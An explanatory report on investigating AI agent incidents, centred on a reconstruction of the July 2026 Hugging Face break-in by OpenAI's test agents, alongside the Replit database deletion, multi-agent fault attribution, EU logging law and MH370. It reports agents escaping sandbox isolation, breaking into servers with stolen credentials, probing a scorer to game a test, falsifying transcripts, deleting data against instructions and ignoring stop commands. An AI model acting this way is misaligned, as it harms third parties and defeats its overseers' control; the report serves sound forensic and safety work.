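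Shambaugh had no way to get those records. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general problem. The victim sees what an agent does but not the account behind it. The company that hosts the language model logs inputs, outputs, times and accounts but doesn't see what the agent does elsewhere. The same problem arose in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which was attributed only when Hugging Face's investigation and OpenAI's connected.

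Chocron and colleagues propose a way to join the two halves. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, places a distinctive code like RMA-7T4Q19 in something the agent is about to read. The body then asks the model's host to search a narrow period of its logs for that code. If each of the six characters after the hyphen can be any letter or digit, there are about 2.2 billion combinations, so a chance match is very unlikely. Chocron and colleagues report near-perfect detection when the operator isn't trying to avoid it.

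An operator who wants to remove the code can have other software paraphrase everything before it reaches the model. For such cases, the researchers build the signal from features the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of topic and tone in a phone call. Removing those features would also make the agent worse at its task.

The method works only if the host cooperates, and it doesn't cover agents whose models run on their owners' computers. A match identifies only an account. In the Matplotlib case, a match might have led investigators to the operator within hours, but they would still have needed the operator's instructions to the agent to find out who chose the attack.

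### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, the technology investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. He reported that the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no further changes. The agent then wrote that it had "panicked" and that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin restored it.

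Nobody disputes that the agent issued the destructive command, but it is unclear why. Its confession is weak evidence, as are other models' accounts of their own motives. Its false statement about recovery might have been an attempt to hide something or a guess about a function the agent had not checked.

Ezell and colleagues' proposed framework suggests better evidence. Investigators would check whether the instruction to make no changes was still in the text the model received when it chose the command. If it wasn't, the model may not have had the instruction at all. If it was, they would look for reasoning about the instruction and for any sign that the agent believed it was working on a test copy. A record of the tool's permissions would show whether anything besides the instruction restricted the agent's access to the live data.

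Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company was separating development databases from live ones. That change reduces the damage whatever the agent's reason was, so it provides little evidence about why the agent deleted the data. The agent's complete log does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agent misunderstood the instruction or knowingly disobeyed it.

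### Finding the responsible agent among several

When several AI agents work together, a complete log can be too long for a person to read. Researchers have therefore tested whether language models can find the agent that caused a failure and the step at which it went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang et al., 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, which uses failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%.

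Finding the step is harder partly because there are many more steps than agents and an early error may do no visible damage until much later. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) had a model work out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently at a given step. The model found the right step in 47.5% of the benchmark's automatically built cases and 29.3% of its hand-built ones.

In *POIROT*, Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) let the agents investigate their own failures. Each agent reviews its part in the session and questions the others, then votes privately on which components were at fault, and software combines the votes. The team used 121 of the Who&When cases to compare this method with a single language model that read the whole log.

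| Model | Agents' combined verdict | Single judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.9% | 30.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 53.7% | 40.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 50.4% | 36.4% |

Most of these systems had three agents, and naming one at random would be right about 36% of the time. The single judges did little better than guessing, and one did worse. The comparison is slightly unfair to the judges, who could also blame several components or none, answers that always counted as wrong in these cases.

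Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then planted faults in two more demanding systems. In one, which simulates robot-assisted physiotherapy for children, the best result was 68% with a single fault and 29% with several at once. The single judge almost never blamed the agent that made the first diagnosis. In 60 trials per model that included a fault in this agent, the judge identified the full set of causes at most twice. It usually reported no fault or blamed an agent further along the chain, the same mistake an investigator makes by stopping at the last component that behaved wrongly.

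In the other system, twelve agents make share-trading decisions. Here the single DeepSeek-based judge blamed the same analyst in 42 of the 85 trials in which something else was at fault. The GPT-OSS 120B judge gave nearly identical answers in all 17 trials of each scenario. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest that the sessions were too long for the judges, which gave a default answer instead.

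Discussion between the agents made the results worse. After reading each other's assessments, agents tended to agree on the same culprit, often the wrong one, and questioning each other did not correct this. Without the sharing and questioning, the method beat the single judge for every model on every test. Interviewing human witnesses separately likewise keeps them from influencing each other.

These agents had no reason to protect themselves, because the faults were either natural or planted by the researchers. An agent that had knowingly done harm might blame another. For now, an automated verdict is useful mainly for suggesting which part of a log to read first.

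### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems can automatically record events throughout their lifetime. The logs must make it possible to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and to monitor how it works in use. The article doesn't mention clock accuracy or tamper-evident storage, and for most systems it doesn't list what each entry must contain. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. Other articles require providers and users of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

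Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the national authority once it has established a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, shortened to 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider can send an incomplete report first, which helps when the cause is still unclear. The care robot's swing would probably not count as a serious incident, because it did not injure the woman.

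The provider must also investigate, but it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. A company that immediately retrained the robot's model after a serious injury, without keeping the old version, could therefore break the law as well as lose the evidence.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring or policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Article 12 applies from these dates. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it covers only high-risk systems, so its reporting duty should take practical effect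 at the same time. Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025.

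## Reconstructing the July 2026 Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers read the agents' transcripts, whereas outsiders never saw the full log of the Replit agent that deleted a database. Two of the researchers came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

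### What the agents did

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. In each task, the agent has to use a specified weakness in a program to obtain a secret string called a flag. From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from the internet and from the other agents. But the sandboxes shared a service that supplied software packages. On the evening of 8 July, an agent began leaving messages on this service in the names of folders, and others soon replied.

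By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this message board, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. An agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet on 10 July. Early the next morning, it discovered how to make a Hugging Face server reveal its files, and that afternoon another agent ran its own code there. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents eventually ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

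Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 19 July, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems and asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that OpenAI's agents had used. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that Hugging Face had already revoked them, which is how OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible. The two companies' matching records showed whose agents had broken in, but not why they did it.

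### What the investigators could see

The researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. To check how much the search had missed, they drew random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They found the writers of only three of the 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI later found six, and its own larger check suggested that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

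For the third visit, OpenAI simply searched for any ExploitGym transcript from that week that mentioned the board's location. This brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts, all with the raw chain of thought. The investigators also had 1.2 million entries from the board. Most were fragments of files that agents had split up to send, and about 63,000 were separate messages.

They then repeated the check with 100 random messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and found the likely writer of six more. METR concludes that the transcripts include the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, but only a little over 90% of the activity itself, because many transcripts have gaps or end early. With a sample of 100, the true share of messages traceable to an exact action could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 97%. Agents also communicated elsewhere, though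 the investigators think this was a small part of the total.

The investigators could trace a message by looking for the action that had written it. This was more reliable than trusting the names on the board, since any agent could post under any name. One agent admitted that it had impersonated another by accident. On 13 July, some agents began adding cryptographic signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, and 19 agents had published keys by the end of the day.

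The transcripts also helped show whether one agent had influenced another. On 9 July, an agent created a folder as its personal mailbox. Another did the same about five hours later, but in its reasoning it treated the mailbox as a new idea, so it had probably not copied the first. Later that day, a third agent looked inside another agent's mailbox, wrote that it would adopt the convention and made its own. Someone who saw only the board could have taken all three mailboxes for one idea spreading.

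### Rebuilding the times

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators reconstructed the missing times from moments when an agent had happened to learn the time, for example by asking its computer for the date. Between two such moments, they assumed that every transcript entry took the same amount of time.

Suppose an agent sees that it is 14:00 at entry 200 and 14:10 at entry 300. The method puts entry 250 at 14:05. But if entry 201 was a program that ran for eight minutes, the other 99 entries shared the remaining two, and entry 250 happened at about 14:09.

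To measure such errors, the investigators hid a known time, estimated it from the times around it and compared the two. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst error was about nine hours. These figures make the method look more accurate than it is, because known times tend to come in clusters, where estimating is easy. The investigators therefore also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. The agent had learned the time at ten of them, and the investigators' times for those were right to within seconds. Their estimates for the other ten were right to within a few minutes.

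That is accurate enough to order the main events. About 11 hours passed between the discovery that let agents read Hugging Face's files and the first code they ran on its servers, so an error of a few minutes could not reverse the order. It is less useful for deciding which of several agents first had an idea. One event appeared to involve the message board's later projects before the board existed, which the investigators suspect may be due to a bad timestamp.

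### Evidence of a purpose

The way the agents organised their work and responded to obstacles makes a malfunction a poor explanation, although a malfunctioning program can also send thousands of strange requests to another company's servers. One agent, which the report calls PHASEONE[big], gave out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work traceable to it. When Hugging Face rejected connections from OpenAI's computers, agents looked for other routes. Once an agent had confirmed that it could read Hugging Face's files, the share of the board's agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%.

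Agents also held back when others objected. One had access to a stranger's email credentials and considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked the board for consent, another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea. A fault that spread through identical software could not explain this exchange, though it could explain a sudden burst of activity.

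Some agents gave up their own chance of success to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked. An agent could leave behind a program that would report to the board after the agent had submitted its answer and shut down. The program could spoil the agent's score, and its report could only help other agents. The agents' reasoning often mentioned helping "peers" or the "collective", so the pursuit of individual high scores doesn't explain everything they did.

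The transcripts also contain direct evidence that agents knew the attack was unwanted. Their instructions limited them to the named weakness. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found that agents often said they were doing something unintended, and found no agent that concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. One agent wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Another called the activity malicious and did not take part. A search of all the transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did so.

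This is misalignment rather than a mistake under the definitions used for model forensics. The strongest reason to question this is that OpenAI had trained the agents to work with other agents in some situations, so they may have treated messages on the board as legitimate instructions. That could explain why an agent accepted an assignment, but not why one wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, or why so few agents acted on such doubts.

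This was much harder to see without the transcripts. Hugging Face had counted about 17,600 automated actions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, but it could not read the agents' reasoning. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and Fortune suggested that the models may not have considered their work cheating. The employee's remark may be accurate for many of the agents. One agent decided on ethical grounds not to reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines, but this caution did not mean that it thought it had permission, and it kept using credentials it had no right to use.

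### The scorer or the answers

METR concludes that the agents broke in mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Early accounts, including The Decoder's, said they had done it to steal the test's solutions. Within hours of the board's creation, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags and could produce the right one for any task. One of them confirmed this by obtaining a real flag and comparing it with a generated one.

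However, the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended weakness. An agent that believes this gains little by stealing a flag it already has, and more by learning how the scorer decides, because it can then make the flag look honestly earned.

The investigators also had an AI model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when the most agents joined. An agent could have several reasons.

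| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The first two figures are too close to settle the question. When the model had to choose one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. The investigators did not check these labels carefully, and note that the two reasons are hard to separate, since an agent might read another's attempt to see how the scorer had judged it. The fact that the agents already had the flags is better evidence. It supports the conclusion for the group as a whole, but some agents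 may well have been looking for solutions.

As far as the investigators know, the agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent got its flag, so the agents could have scored perfectly without attacking anyone. An investigator who knew only the real scoring rules would have found the attack pointless and might have taken it for a malfunction. The attack makes sense only given what the agents believed, and the evidence for those beliefs is in their reasoning and messages.

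### How impossible tasks contributed

ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited through the intended weakness. This was unintentional, because it is often hard to tell whether a weakness is usable. The agent that started the main board had spent hours on such a task. It concluded that the intended weakness could never reveal the flag, and in its first message it asked other agents for ideas.

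Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives a figure from OpenAI's report that points the same way. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among the hardest 22%. A task from that group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other:

(93 / 22) / (7 / 78) ≈ 47

This doesn't prove that impossible tasks caused the cheating. Agents with hard tasks also ran longer, which gave them more time to find the board. Rerunning the same agents with only solvable tasks would test the cause directly.

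Two earlier events at OpenAI suggest that impossible tasks also affect agents' behavior outside ExploitGym, even when the tasks are not about hacking. On 8 May, according to OpenAI, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet from online files it could not reach, and it tried to break through the package service to get them. Four days later, another agent needed a missing protein database and left a note asking other agents to upload it.

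The same episodes suggest that training was also a cause. Most of the attackers were instances of an internal model that had trained while agents could use such a board, so it may have learned to look for one. In that case, the impossible tasks would explain when the agents started to cheat, and the training would explain why they turned to each other.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain entries that the agents falsified. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They argue that if some agents had progressed to forgeries too good to notice, there should also be some of middling quality, and they found none. This argument is reasonable, but their automated search missed at least one case they already knew about, so the true number is probably higher.

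The falsified entries affect the record of what the agents did more than the evidence of why they did it. The agents wanted to fool the scorer about their actions, and a search for agents planning to manipulate their chain of thought found none. The investigators do not know why the agents ignored their chain of thought, which a scorer with the full transcript could also have read.

A more serious weakness is that an AI model did most of the reading, because people could not read over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, in six days. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was also behind about 5% of the agents involved. It made errors, such as overlooking a large amount of data for a chart, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging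 Face's code under a harmless description, but the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When asked to review the case, another copy of the model suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

The investigators found no sign that the model had lied to them, but they could not rule it out. If the model was biased towards the agents, the most doubtful finding is that the agents rarely tried to deceive people, because the model would tend to miss such attempts. The finding that the agents knew they were out of bounds is safer, because a model with that bias would be unlikely to invent it, and because the finding rests partly on quotations that the investigators published.

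The investigators could not use the internal model, which about 95% of the agents ran on. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. So nobody could run counterfactual tests on the main attacker, such as checking whether it would have left Hugging Face alone if its instructions had said that the scorer looked only at the flag.

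### OpenAI's account and the terms of access

OpenAI's report, published on the same day, covers more time than METR's and gives less detail about motives. It calls the agents' actions unintended and "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". It says the agents went to Hugging Face because they inferred that it might host relevant models, datasets and solutions. This explanation is closer to the early accounts than to METR's. The attack was not a plain malfunction in either version. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the actions were misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports the company's conclusion that alignment had failed as much as security.

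OpenAI's report is more informative about what people at the company missed. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using the package service as a message board, but advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the service had crashed, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it. They repaired the weakness, and testing resumed two days later. The company says its incident response leaders did not grasp the significance of the message board at the time. The report does not give the agents' exact prompt, as Forlini points out. The prompt would help readers judge how clearly the agents knew the limits of their task.

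The investigators did not see this report before publication and could not check its claims. Their agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions and the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. It excluded how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. OpenAI asked for one additional question, whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed. That is a fair question, but answering it directs attention to the test rather than the training, which nobody from outside could examine.

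OpenAI could also remove any non-public information. It limited raw chain-of-thought excerpts to 30, compared with over 100 in the private version, so the investigators had to paraphrase others. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

Critics objected that the team was too small and the scope too narrow, and that a company with the power to cut the text should not get credit for an independent investigation. Some also thought it unacceptable to rely on a model that had taken part. In OpenAI's favour, it invited the researchers back twice and supplied the larger set of transcripts after they showed that the first was incomplete. The published findings are also unflattering to the company, but readers cannot check what OpenAI removed. METR acknowledges that it knew a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future,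 and that this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

### The case for independent investigation

In late July, just before its first visit, METR had set out what a full investigation would need. The Decoder's summary of that proposal lets readers compare the access METR wanted with the access it got.

| Access METR proposed | Access in this case |
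|---|---|
| Run every model involved | Only GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Read complete transcripts | About 1,300, some with gaps |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | None |
| Retrain without parts of the data to see what changes | None |

Most of the missing items would show where the behaviour came from. The investigators could establish what the agents did and what they were trying to achieve, but not whether training had rewarded similar cheating or whether OpenAI's planned changes would remove the tendency. OpenAI may be able to answer these questions, but it has a stake in the answers.

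The incident also shows how much a company's first selection of evidence can leave out. The investigators did not learn until their third visit, when they had the larger set of evidence, that agents had successfully falsified transcript entries. If they had stopped after the planned two days, their report would have lacked that finding and much of the sequence of events. They went back because OpenAI invited them, whereas transport accident investigators, such as those who examined the Qantas dive, have legal powers to demand evidence.

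## What can still be known when a monitoring channel is lost

A monitoring channel is any means of learning what a system sensed, computed or did, such as a log, a radio link or a written chain of thought. If one is lost, the surviving records may not be enough to establish what caused the system's behavior. For example, the Hugging Face investigators needed the transcripts to show what goal OpenAI's agents were pursuing.

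### Why better analysis does not help

Investigators can distinguish two possible causes only by observations that would differ between them. If the lost channel recorded the only such observations, no analysis of the remaining data can show which cause was responsible.

The last claim follows from what an analysis is. Any method, from a technician's checklist to a neural network, turns data into an answer, and the same data give the same answer. Let O(a) be everything observers still have after cause a, and O(b) everything they have after cause b. Then

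O(a) = O(b) implies f(O(a)) = f(O(b))

for every method f. In terms of probability, the remaining data have a likelihood ratio of 1, so the investigator's starting estimate stays where it was.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that the remaining data are the same in both cases. A commanded swing of the care robot's arm might start more smoothly than one set off by an electrical glitch. If the robot recorded its motor current a thousand times a second, someone may find that difference years later in data that everyone thought useless. The argument applies only when the records match in every measurable respect.

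### The definition of diagnosability

Sampath and colleagues turned this idea into an exact property in *Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems* (1995). They describe a system by the sequences of events it can produce, some of which observers see and some of which they don't. Let P(s) be what is left of a sequence s after deleting the events nobody observes. A fault is diagnosable if there is a number n such that, for every sequence s that ends with the fault and every continuation t of at least n events,

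every possible sequence u with P(u) = P(st) contains the fault.

At most n events after the fault, observers can be certain that it happened, because every sequence of events that could have produced the same observations includes it.

For the care robot, let C be a command from the network, M the movement of the arm and h a status message that the robot stores every second. An investigator cannot see the glitch itself. The table shows the first few entries the investigator would find.

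| What happened | Commands logged | Commands not logged | Commands not logged, glitch leaves fault code F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command, then motion | C M h h h | M h h h | M h h h |
| Glitch, then motion | M h h h | M h h h | M h h F |

When commands are logged, a movement with no C before it must come from the glitch. Without the commands, the two records are identical however long the investigator waits. The fault code makes the glitch identifiable again, but not from the first three entries alone.

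The *diagnosis index* in the software documentation of FAU, a German university, has a similar example. The diagnosing software can't determine from one occurrence of a certain event whether the failure has happened, because the event can occur with or without it. Two occurrences in a row can only follow the failure, and the failure always produces the second one, so the system is diagnosable.

A glitch is diagnosable only if it can always be told apart from a command. If the robot's glitch leaves a code only half the time, it is not diagnosable, because some glitches will never look different from a command. The system can still give clear evidence about a particular incident, since an investigator who finds the code knows that the incident was a glitch.

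A monitoring system can also report a fault too late to help. *Formal Design of Asynchronous Fault Detection and Identification Components* (2015) discusses an alarm for a failed power supply, which has to sound before the battery runs out. If a robot keeps only its last few minutes of data, a fault code that appears an hour after the swing may be recorded when the data that would explain it is already gone.

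Engineers can check for these problems before anything goes wrong. They build a model of the robot and have software search for two endless sequences of events, one with the fault and one without, that look the same to observers. They can use each such pair to find an event that may be worth logging. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, reports that efficient procedures exist for deciding whether a system is diagnosable. These procedures consider only the causes in the model, so an intruder nobody thought to include could still imitate the glitch perfectly.

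### Logs that are incomplete or divided

*A Uniform Framework for Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems with Unreliable Sensors* (2022) extends the definition of diagnosability to sensors that may report the same event differently on different occasions. If the command log sometimes drops an entry, as real logs do, a missing C no longer proves a glitch, and the system is no longer strictly diagnosable.

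Investigators usually don't need certainty, though. If the log drops one command in 1,000, a missing entry is 1,000 times as likely after a glitch as after a command, so it strongly suggests a glitch unless glitches are extremely rare. But the one-in-1,000 estimate must hold for the incident being investigated, and it is useless if an intruder deleted entries.

Evidence may also survive in two places, neither of which is enough alone. Suppose the supplier's server records the commands it sends but not the arm's movements, while the robot records only the movements. If a glitch moves the arm, the server's log looks as if nothing had happened, and the robot's log looks as if a command had been sent. Together, the logs show a movement without a command. *Runtime Verification* uses the term codiagnosability for the stronger property that at least one observer can make the diagnosis alone. The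 robot lacks this property, so its owner and the supplier have to share their logs.

### What remained of flight MH370

Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 left Kuala Lumpur for Beijing at 00:42 on 8 March 2014 with 239 people on board. It turned back over the Malay Peninsula, flew on for hours and disappeared. All times in the table are Malaysian time. The times for the loss of contact come from Werfelman (2018), *‘Manual Inputs’*, and the satellite times come from the official report.

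| Channel | Last signal | What it normally provides |
|---|---|---|
| ACARS, an automatic reporting system | 01:07 | Reports from the aircraft's systems |
| Voice radio | 01:19 | The crew's own account |
| Transponder | About 01:21 | The aircraft's identity on air traffic control screens |
| Military radar | 02:22 | An echo showing position |
| Satellite link | 08:19 | A connection for calls and data |

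The satellite link had also gone down, but at 02:25, three minutes after the last radar echo, the aircraft's equipment logged on again. From then on, it exchanged short automatic messages, known as handshakes, with a ground station about once an hour. The handshakes carried no speech and no reports on the aircraft's systems. Two telephone calls from the ground went unanswered.

The ground station had recorded how long each handshake reply took, although the handshakes weren't designed to locate an aircraft. Radio signals travel about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so each extra millisecond in the round trip means the aircraft is about 150 kilometres further from the satellite. The places on the Earth's surface at a given distance from the satellite form a ring. Small shifts in the signal's frequency also gave some information about how the aircraft was moving.

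According to the ATSB's *Assistance to Malaysian Ministry of Transport*, Australian defence scientists combined the satellite data with wind and temperature records and a model of how the aircraft could fly. They calibrated their method on other Boeing 777 flights, including earlier ones by the same aircraft. They then mapped the probabilities for where the aircraft crossed the sixth ring, and the analysts extended that map to the seventh and last ring.

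The analysis used information that had been in the delays all along, since an aircraft in a different place would have replied after a different time. The delay did not depend on who was flying, so the handshakes could narrow down where the aircraft went but not who, if anyone, was steering it.

The *Safety Investigation Report* (2018) by the Malaysian ICAO Annex 13 Safety Investigation Team for MH370 notes that the aircraft stayed in the air for more than seven hours. It infers that the autopilot was probably working, at least in its basic modes, and that much of the electrical system had power. This counts against explanations in which a failure brought the aircraft down quickly.

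The investigators also recreated two of the aircraft's turns in seven simulator sessions. They concluded that the change of course probably resulted from manual inputs, but could not say who made them or exclude a third party. They found no plausible failure that would explain the lost communications, the diversion and the later route, but had too little evidence to rule one out. They said they were "unable to determine the real cause".

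Evidence on the ground was also incomplete. Werfelman reports that the captain's home flight simulator contained seven manually entered points that, if joined, lead from Kuala Lumpur to the southern Indian Ocean. Investigators could not establish whether the points came from one saved file or several, so the points may never have formed a single route. The investigators found no simulated route similar to the one the aircraft flew, and no reported change in either pilot's behaviour.

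*Active Fault Isolation for Discrete Event Systems* (2023) calls a system diagnosable if observers can tell that a fault has occurred, and isolatable if they can also tell which type it was. The distinction fits MH370, where observers could tell from the surviving channels that something had gone badly wrong, but not what kind of cause was responsible.

Later searches have not changed this. KIOS's *12 years on, renewed hunt for missing Malaysia Airlines flight* (2026) reports that Ocean Infinity searched about 7,571 square kilometres of seabed between March 2025 and January 2026, roughly half the agreed area, without confirming any wreckage. In June 2026, Malaysia extended the company's contract by a year, according to ABC News' *Malaysia extends search for MH370 for another year, keeping families’ hopes alive* (2026). No one appears to have reported finding the wreck since then.

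### Silence as evidence

The loss of a signal does not by itself reveal the cause, because a broken transponder and one that somebody has switched off both stop replying. According to the official report, MH370's communications were more likely to have been turned off or to have lost power, "whether with intent or otherwise", than to have stopped because the equipment itself failed. That qualification matters because even a deliberate act can be a response to a fault. For example, a crew that smells burning may switch off electrical equipment to stop a fire.

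A missed report also shows only roughly when a channel failed. ACARS normally sent a report every 30 minutes. After the message at 01:07, the next was due at about 01:37, so the system could have stopped at any time in between. The missing report alone can't show whether ACARS failed before or after the transponder. Similarly, if a robot sends its supplier a status message once an hour, a missed message can't show when in that hour the channel failed.

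The timing of the transponder's loss is more informative. The signal vanished about 66 seconds after the crew's last radio call, as the flight was passing from Malaysian to Vietnamese controllers. If a failure were equally likely at any moment of the planned flight of almost six hours, the chance of it happening in those 66 seconds would be about 0.3%. But a loss of signal after any other handover would have seemed just as suspicious, so if the route had six handovers, the chance would be about 2%. The timing somewhat favours a person's act over a random failure, but it doesn't show who acted or why.

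Events after a silence can narrow down its possible causes. The satellite equipment came back on at 02:25, which rules out a failure that destroyed it. The official investigators think that somebody or something interrupted its power and then restored it, but they could not establish why. They think the last log-on, at 08:19, probably happened because the engines ran out of fuel and stopped, which shut down the generators, and a small auxiliary engine then briefly restored power.

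In another recent case, an air ambulance flying from Bermuda to Boston with six people on board crashed into the Atlantic on 3 October 2026. According to Head Topics' *Cockpit voice recorder recovered from Nova Scotia air ambulance crash site*, a summary of other outlets' reports, the pilot had reported electrical difficulties and declared an emergency before controllers lost contact. If that is right, an electrical fault is the leading explanation for the lost contact, though not necessarily for the crash.

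Canadian investigators announced on 2 November that they had located the cockpit voice recorder (The Canadian Press, *N.S. RCMP recovered cockpit voice recorder of downed Ontario air ambulance*, 2026), but they have not published a cause. The recorder itself needs electricity, so the same fault may have cut the recording short.

### Air France 447 and records that still exist

Air France Flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. In its last minutes, the Airbus A330 had sent automatic maintenance messages that pointed to inconsistent airspeed readings. The messages suggested what had gone wrong with the instruments but did not show how the pilots had responded.

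An underwater vessel found the wreck nearly two years later, and salvage crews recovered both flight recorders in May 2011. According to Werfelman's summary, the French investigators then established that ice crystals had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, the crew had responded incorrectly to the unreliable readings, and the aircraft had stalled.

The recorders of Flight 447 contained the answer from the day of the crash, and the investigators lacked only access to them. The care robot's unlogged command is a worse kind of loss, because no record of it ever existed. The investigators' skill has little to do with this difference.

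Some of MH370's flight records may be recoverable, while others may be permanently lost. The data recorder stores about 25 hours, so it could provide data for the entire flight if anyone finds it in readable condition. The voice recorder keeps only the last two hours. If it ran until the end of the flight, it overwrote whatever people said in the cockpit when the aircraft turned back.

Recovered recorders don't always settle a case either. Searchers found both recorders of EgyptAir Flight 804, which crashed into the Mediterranean in May 2016. The data showed a fire on board, but investigators still disagree about what started it.

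### Evidence that disappears when an agent stops

Stopping an AI agent that is doing damage can make it harder to find out why it acted, because much of the evidence may exist only while the agent is running. That evidence can include the text the model is working from, the programs it has started and temporary files that its computer deletes on shutdown.

AI Investigations, a practitioner's website about investigating AI incidents, recommends stopping an agent in stages. Responders first revoke its credentials so it can no longer log in to other systems, then disconnect it from the network. Next they suspend it, which freezes its memory so they can copy it, and they shut it down only as a last step. This is sound advice if the first steps are quick, but if an agent is deleting a hospital's records, losing some evidence is clearly better than waiting.

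The website also advises against immediately asking the agent why it did something. The question and answer become part of the session, and the agent may later act on them. Investigators do better to copy the session first and question the copy.

Evidence can disappear without a shutdown. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text, so in a long session the agent's software may replace earlier parts with a short summary, which is called context compaction. If the summary leaves out an instruction, the model no longer has it.

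In February 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw deleted large numbers of emails belonging to a director of alignment at Meta, although she had told it not to take any action. It also ignored commands to stop. The most common explanation is that compaction had removed her instruction, but AI Investigations notes that this is her own reconstruction and that nobody else has examined it.

It is plausible that compaction removed the instruction, but an agent that still had the instruction and disregarded it could have deleted the same emails. If only the original conversation and the empty inbox survive, investigators can't tell which happened. A copy of the text the model received just before the first deletion would show whether the instruction was still there. Compaction would not explain why the agent did not obey the later commands to stop, unless those commands never reached the model.

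According to AI Investigations, there is no standard for preserving an agent's session, the actions it carried out, or the text in the model's context when it failed. Yet software could automatically save that text before and after every compaction, with little overhead.

### When the reasoning is no longer readable

A model's written reasoning is an unusual monitoring channel because investigators use it to find out which explanations to test. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* distinguishes this use from monitorability, which Guan and colleagues define as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. A chain of thought that lets a monitor reliably detect cheating is monitorable in this sense, even if no person can understand the text.

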